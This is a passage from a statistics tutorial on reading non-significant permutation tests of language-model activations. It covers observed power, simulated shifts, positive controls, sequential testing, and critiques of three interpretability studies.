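Some statistics packages offer another number, the "observed power". It is the power that the test would have if the true effect were exactly the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey show that this is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic,

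observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z),

where z is the observed statistic in standard errors. Since z also determines p, each p-value has exactly one observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 50% |

A non-significant result of this kind always has an observed power below 50%, so "the test was not significant, but its power was low" is true of every such result, even when no difference exists. The University of Texas's *COMMON MISTEAKS* adds that the calculation ignores practical significance, because it uses the observed effect instead of one that would matter in practice.

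The psychology blog Replication Index has defended power calculations from completed studies, but its post *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test. Another of its posts, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues against extending this criticism to every power analysis done after data collection. The warning seems right, because the power to detect a separation of 1 is the same whether the researcher computes it before or after the study, as long as the 1 doesn't come from the result. However, this power calculation can't replace the upper bound.

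### Adding a known shift to the activations

The formulas assume roughly normal noise and a plain centroid test. To check the actual test on the actual data, the researcher can add an artificial difference and see whether the test finds it:

1. Shuffle the labels of the 200 stored activation vectors, so that any real difference between the topics mostly disappears.
2. Add a vector of length 1 to the 100 that now carry the label "medical".
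3. Run the complete permutation test on the result, with new shuffles of its own.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and count the significant results.

In the even space, with 100 questions per class, the test detects a shift of size 1 in about 14% of runs, size 2 in 71%, and size 3 in nearly all. This simulation uses each vector exactly once per run, unlike the planning simulation in the section on sample size, so it avoids the duplicates that make a small pool look noisier than it is.

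The researcher can use the same artificial data to run an equivalence test without the formula, by also recording the corrected squared separation in each run. If at most 5% of the recorded values are as low as the value from the real data, a separation of 1 is implausible. With the 450 questions per class in the table above, about 2% would be as low as the real value of 0.10, so a separation of 1 is implausible. With 50 per class, about 49% would be as low as the real value of 0.92, so the test does not rule out a separation of 1.

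The shift should come before any scaling or other processing. Its token position also matters, because averaging over twenty tokens reduces a shift of 5 units at one token to 0.25, so a test on averages may be unable to detect a feature that appears at one word. It is also worth trying several directions, including one in which the activations vary a lot.

To check whether the statistic is the problem, the researcher can add other kinds of difference. Instead of shifting the relabeled medical vectors, they can move each one 20% further from the vectors' centroid. The centroid test will detect this difference in about 5% of runs, however many questions there are, while PERMDISP may detect it nearly every time. If a test's detection rate stays at 5% even for large differences, the researcher needs a different statistic rather than more data.

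### Positive controls

An artificial shift can't reveal mistakes made before the activations were stored, such as recording the wrong token, loading the wrong layer or matching labels to the wrong questions. A positive control can catch these errors. The researcher runs the whole procedure on a category that the model clearly represents, such as whether a question is in English or French, using the same layer, code and number of questions.

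If the test misses the difference between English and French questions, a non-significant result for medical and legal questions is little evidence that they don't differ. Detecting the language difference shows that the procedure works for large differences, but English and French questions may be ten times as far apart as medical and legal ones. In that case, the control gives almost no information about power for a separation of 1. The researcher can make the control more demanding by using fewer questions or a subtler category. It is also better to use control questions with the same format and length as the main ones, since a difference in format alone might make the control succeed.

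### What happens as the sample grows

The first two explanations lead to different patterns as the number of questions grows. The table shows these patterns for the even space with 9,999 shuffles, and its last two columns give the average and standard deviation of the corrected squared separation.

| Questions per class | Median p, no separation | Median p, separation of 1 | Estimate, no separation | Estimate, separation of 1 |
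|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 ± 3.6 | 1 ± 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 ± 0.9 | 1 ± 0.9 |
| 450 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0.2 |

If the classes don't differ, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at any sample size, so a p-value of 0.9 with 1,000 questions is no more typical than one of 0.2. The estimated separation approaches zero as the sample grows. If the classes are weakly separated, the p-values instead fall towards the smallest value the shuffles allow, and the estimated separation approaches a value above zero.

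Two equally large classes that differ only in scatter follow the "no separation" columns, for the reason given earlier.

A researcher who already has 450 questions per class can compute the estimate on random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 to see whether it stabilizes as the sample grows. The subsets share questions with the full set, so their estimates don't independently confirm the full-sample result, and the bound from all 450 is still the best summary.

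### Adding questions until p falls below 0.05

More data can make a weak separation significant, but adding questions and retesting whenever a result isn't significant raises the chance of a false positive. In the even space, testing at 50 questions per class and again at 100 gives a false positive about 9% of the time. Testing at up to five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800) raises this to about 19%. A researcher who kept adding questions and retesting without limit would eventually get a significant result even if the classes didn't differ.

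The simplest remedy is to fix the number of questions in advance and test once. If the researcher wants the option to stop early, planning five tests at the 0.01 level keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. Clinical trials use group-sequential designs, which set the levels more efficiently.

When the researcher doesn't know how many tests there will be, a different kind of sequential test works. The researcher runs a separate permutation test on each new batch of questions and converts its p-value, p, into a score of 1/(2√p), which averages at most 1 if the classes don't differ. The researcher multiplies the scores from successive batches and stops when the product reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the product ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. For example, batches with p-values of 0.04, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 have scores of 2.5, 3.5, 1.6 and 2.2, so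 the product passes 20 at the fourth batch. This method loses power because it never compares questions from different batches.

A researcher who keeps adding questions until the upper bound drops below the threshold will also call too many separations negligible, so this rule too needs a fixed sample size or a correction for repeated testing.

### The emotion-vignette study

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) asks whether language models detect emotional meaning or only emotion words such as "devastated". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn nearby. Each of the eight emotions has three topics, with four scenes on each. The topics for grief are bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts on the same topics are neutral.

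The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used a permutation test to check whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble each other across topics. The test statistic was the cosine gap, which is the average cosine similarity between vignettes of the same emotion minus the average between vignettes of different emotions. None of the 48 results, one for each of eight emotions in each of six models, was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

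Keeman reports simulations in which 12 vignettes per emotion gave 80% power only for gaps of at least 0.009. Most observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005, so Keeman rightly concludes that the null results are not evidence of absence. However, the estimate that the tests had 20–40% power is an observed power, since it comes from the observed gaps. It is also too high for the smallest gaps. If power is 80% for a gap of 0.009, a normal approximation gives about 40% for 0.005 but only 9% for 0.001.

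The figure of 0.009 can't apply to all six models either. The two smallest p-values were both for grief:

| Model | Similarity within grief | Similarity to other emotions | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.154 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.991 | 0.961 | 0.030 | 0.004 |

A gap of 0.154 is 17 times the supposed detectable minimum and should have produced a far smaller p-value. Judging by the gaps and p-values, the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power was roughly 0.15 in the first model and 0.03 in the second. Cosine similarities vary much more in some models than in others, so each model needs its own minimum.

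Keeman treats grief as a promising signal because it appears in two models from different families. But both results come from the same 12 grief vignettes. If these happen to resemble each other in style, that similarity could produce the signal in several models. In the other four models, the p-values for grief ranged from 0.08 to 0.68.

### Would three times as many vignettes be enough?

Keeman estimates that about three times as many vignettes, 12 per topic instead of 4, would give enough power to detect gaps of the observed size. The number needed depends on how quickly the noise shrinks as the number of vignettes, n, grows. A vignette with an unusual activation vector has a low similarity to all the others, and noise from this source falls as 1/√n. In the most favourable case, where such differences between vignettes don't matter, the noise falls as 1/n, the same rate as for a weak centroid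 separation.

| Gap to detect | Increase if noise falls as 1/√n | Vignettes per emotion | Increase if noise falls as 1/n | Vignettes per emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.2 times | 39 | 1.8 times | 22 |
| 0.003 | 9 times | 108 | 3 times | 36 |
| 0.001 | 81 times | 972 | 9 times | 108 |

Tripling the number of vignettes would be about enough to detect the largest of the typical gaps, but far too little for the smallest. The table also assumes the 0.009 is accurate, so some models would need more. It would be better to base the sample size on the smallest gap that matters, which the study doesn't specify. Detecting a gap of 0.001 would take 972 vignettes per emotion, which is unnecessary if a gap that small doesn't matter.

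### Did the probes recognise emotions or topics?

On the same vignettes, probes trained to tell the eight emotions apart had an AUROC (the AUC described earlier) of 0.93 to 0.99. This seems to show that the activations contain information about the emotion and that the cosine gap was the wrong statistic.

But the probes may have had an easier task than the permutation test, which measured similarity across topics. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the texts and tests on the rest. The folds kept the emotions in proportion, but Keeman doesn't describe any grouping by topic. If the folds ignored topic, a held-out vignette about bereavement would usually have about three others on the same emotion and topic in the training set. A probe could then detect bereavement and output "grief" without learning anything that applies to grief over a ruined career. A comparable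 probe would be trained on two topics for each emotion and tested on the third.

Another of Keeman's results is more informative. Probes trained on 80 crowdsourced texts that do contain emotion words had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 on the vignettes. These probes never saw the vignettes' scenes, so some information about emotion probably carries over between texts. Shared subject matter could still raise the AUROC, since people often write about deaths when they write about grief.

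The study also contains something like a positive control. Probes that separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones had an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all six models. In the model where Keeman checked whether the probes were just detecting vivid writing, none of 24 vivid but neutral descriptions was classified as emotional. So the stored activations are probably sound. But this doesn't validate the cross-topic test, which used a different statistic and far fewer texts per class. Running the cross-topic test on 12 emotional and 12 neutral texts would have been a closer control.

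The result doesn't settle whether emotions cluster across topics. The probe results make a complete absence of emotion information unlikely, but they don't show how large the gap is.

### Eight p-values of 1.00

Researchers sometimes wrongly blame low power for a non-significant result. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, propose that the layers of a language model form three segments with distinct functions. They located the two boundaries between segments in each of eight Llama and Qwen models, added noise to the segments and measured how much the generated text changed. For comparison, they did the same with 20 sets of random boundaries. All eight permutation tests gave p = 1.00, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to insufficient power with only 20 trials.

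A test with low power gives p-values spread out between 0 and 1, with slightly more small ones than large ones. With 20 random trials and no ties, a p-value has 21 possible values. If the null hypothesis were true and the tests were independent, the chance that all eight p-values equal 1.00 would be (1/21)⁸, or about 3 in 100 billion.

A run of such values normally suggests an effect in the opposite direction, with every random set of boundaries producing a larger change than the proposed ones. But the published averages contradict this:

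| Model | Proposed boundaries | Random boundaries, mean ± SD | Difference in SDs | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.17 | 1.71 ± 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.26 | 5.34 ± 5.75 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.64 ± 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.70 | 2.23 ± 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.87 | 1.77 ± 1.87 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.06 | 1.31 ± 1.04 | 1.68 | 0.05 |
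| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 1.65 ± 3.83 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.67 | 1.88 ± 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed random values. In five models, the proposed boundaries had a larger effect than the random average, so the random values can't all have been larger. Testing in the other direction doesn't explain the result either, because then the remaining three models couldn't have p = 1.00. A two-sided test would require all 20 random values for Qwen1.5-14B to lie at least 1.68 standard deviations from their own mean, which is impossible.

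The most likely explanation is therefore a faulty statistic or a mistake in the code. For example, a test always gives p = 1 if shuffling leaves its statistic unchanged. Multiplying each p-value by a large number of tests and capping the result at 1 would also produce a run of p-values equal to 1, though Zhang and colleagues describe lowering the significance level instead.

Their remedy of at least 50 random trials wouldn't help much because extra random boundaries, like extra shuffles, don't add data. Zhang and colleagues treat the trials as a sample size and calculate that 14 are enough for 80% power in the model with the largest effect. They ran 20 and still got a p-value of 1.00 for that model, which should have made them question the calculation. A better reason to run more trials is that 20 are too few for any result to reach the study's corrected significance level of 0.0083, which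 requires at least 119.

### Printing the detectable effect beside a null result

In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) took a language model that can name pictures and damaged it by adding noise to the weights of one layer. They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise, then trained a second network to infer these three settings from the model's naming errors. Finally, they applied this network to the errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

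For 108 people in six diagnostic groups, they tested whether the inferred settings differed between groups. The inferred noise strength didn't differ significantly (permutation p = 0.48). Beside this result, a supplementary table prints the smallest effect that the test could detect with 80% power and a 95% confidence interval. The effect is η², the share of variation that lies between groups. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other groupings:

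| Grouping | Observed η² | Minimum detectable η² | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups | 0 | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Two small groups merged | 0 | 0.111 | 0.128 |
| Without people who have no aphasia | 0 | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Groups of at least ten | 0 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| Three levels of severity | 0 | 0.089 | 0.084 |

By convention, an η² of 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large. The main analysis doesn't rule out a large effect, because its interval extends to 0.166, even though its detectable effect (0.119) is below 0.14. None of the five analyses rules out a medium effect.

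The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because Yang and colleagues computed them by resampling the participants. This adds noise to the group differences, and noise raises η² just as it raises the observed centroid separation. Yang and colleagues also report the power at the observed effect for the significant results, which adds no information beyond the p-values. Each null result does come with a minimum detectable effect and an interval, so readers can apply their own threshold. These tests concern settings inferred from errors, not activations, but a table of centroid tests could use the same columns.

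### A decision procedure

Before testing, the researcher chooses the statistic, the blocks, the number of questions and the smallest separation that matters. If a centroid test then gives a non-significant result, the researcher uses the following steps to decide what it shows.

1. **Check the procedure.** Run the positive control. If the test misses a category that the model clearly represents, fix the procedure before interpreting anything. Do the same if p-values pile up near 1.
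2. **Compute the upper bound on the separation.** If it is at or above the threshold, the verdict is *undecided*. The researcher can report the bound and the minimum detectable separation, then plan a larger study with a fixed size or a sequential test.
3. **If the bound is below the threshold, the centroid separation is *negligible*.** This is enough if the claim is only about the centroids. It also holds when a larger study finds a significant separation below the threshold.
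4. **If the claim is that the layer holds no information about the category, *try another statistic*.** Add a radial and an exclusive-or difference to the activations and see which of the statistics described earlier find them. Each statistic needs its own threshold and upper bound, and the significance level has to allow for the number of tests.

The test on the 450 medical and 450 legal questions gave p = 0.40. The upper bound of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, so the separation between centroids is negligible. The layer may still hold information about the topic in another form.
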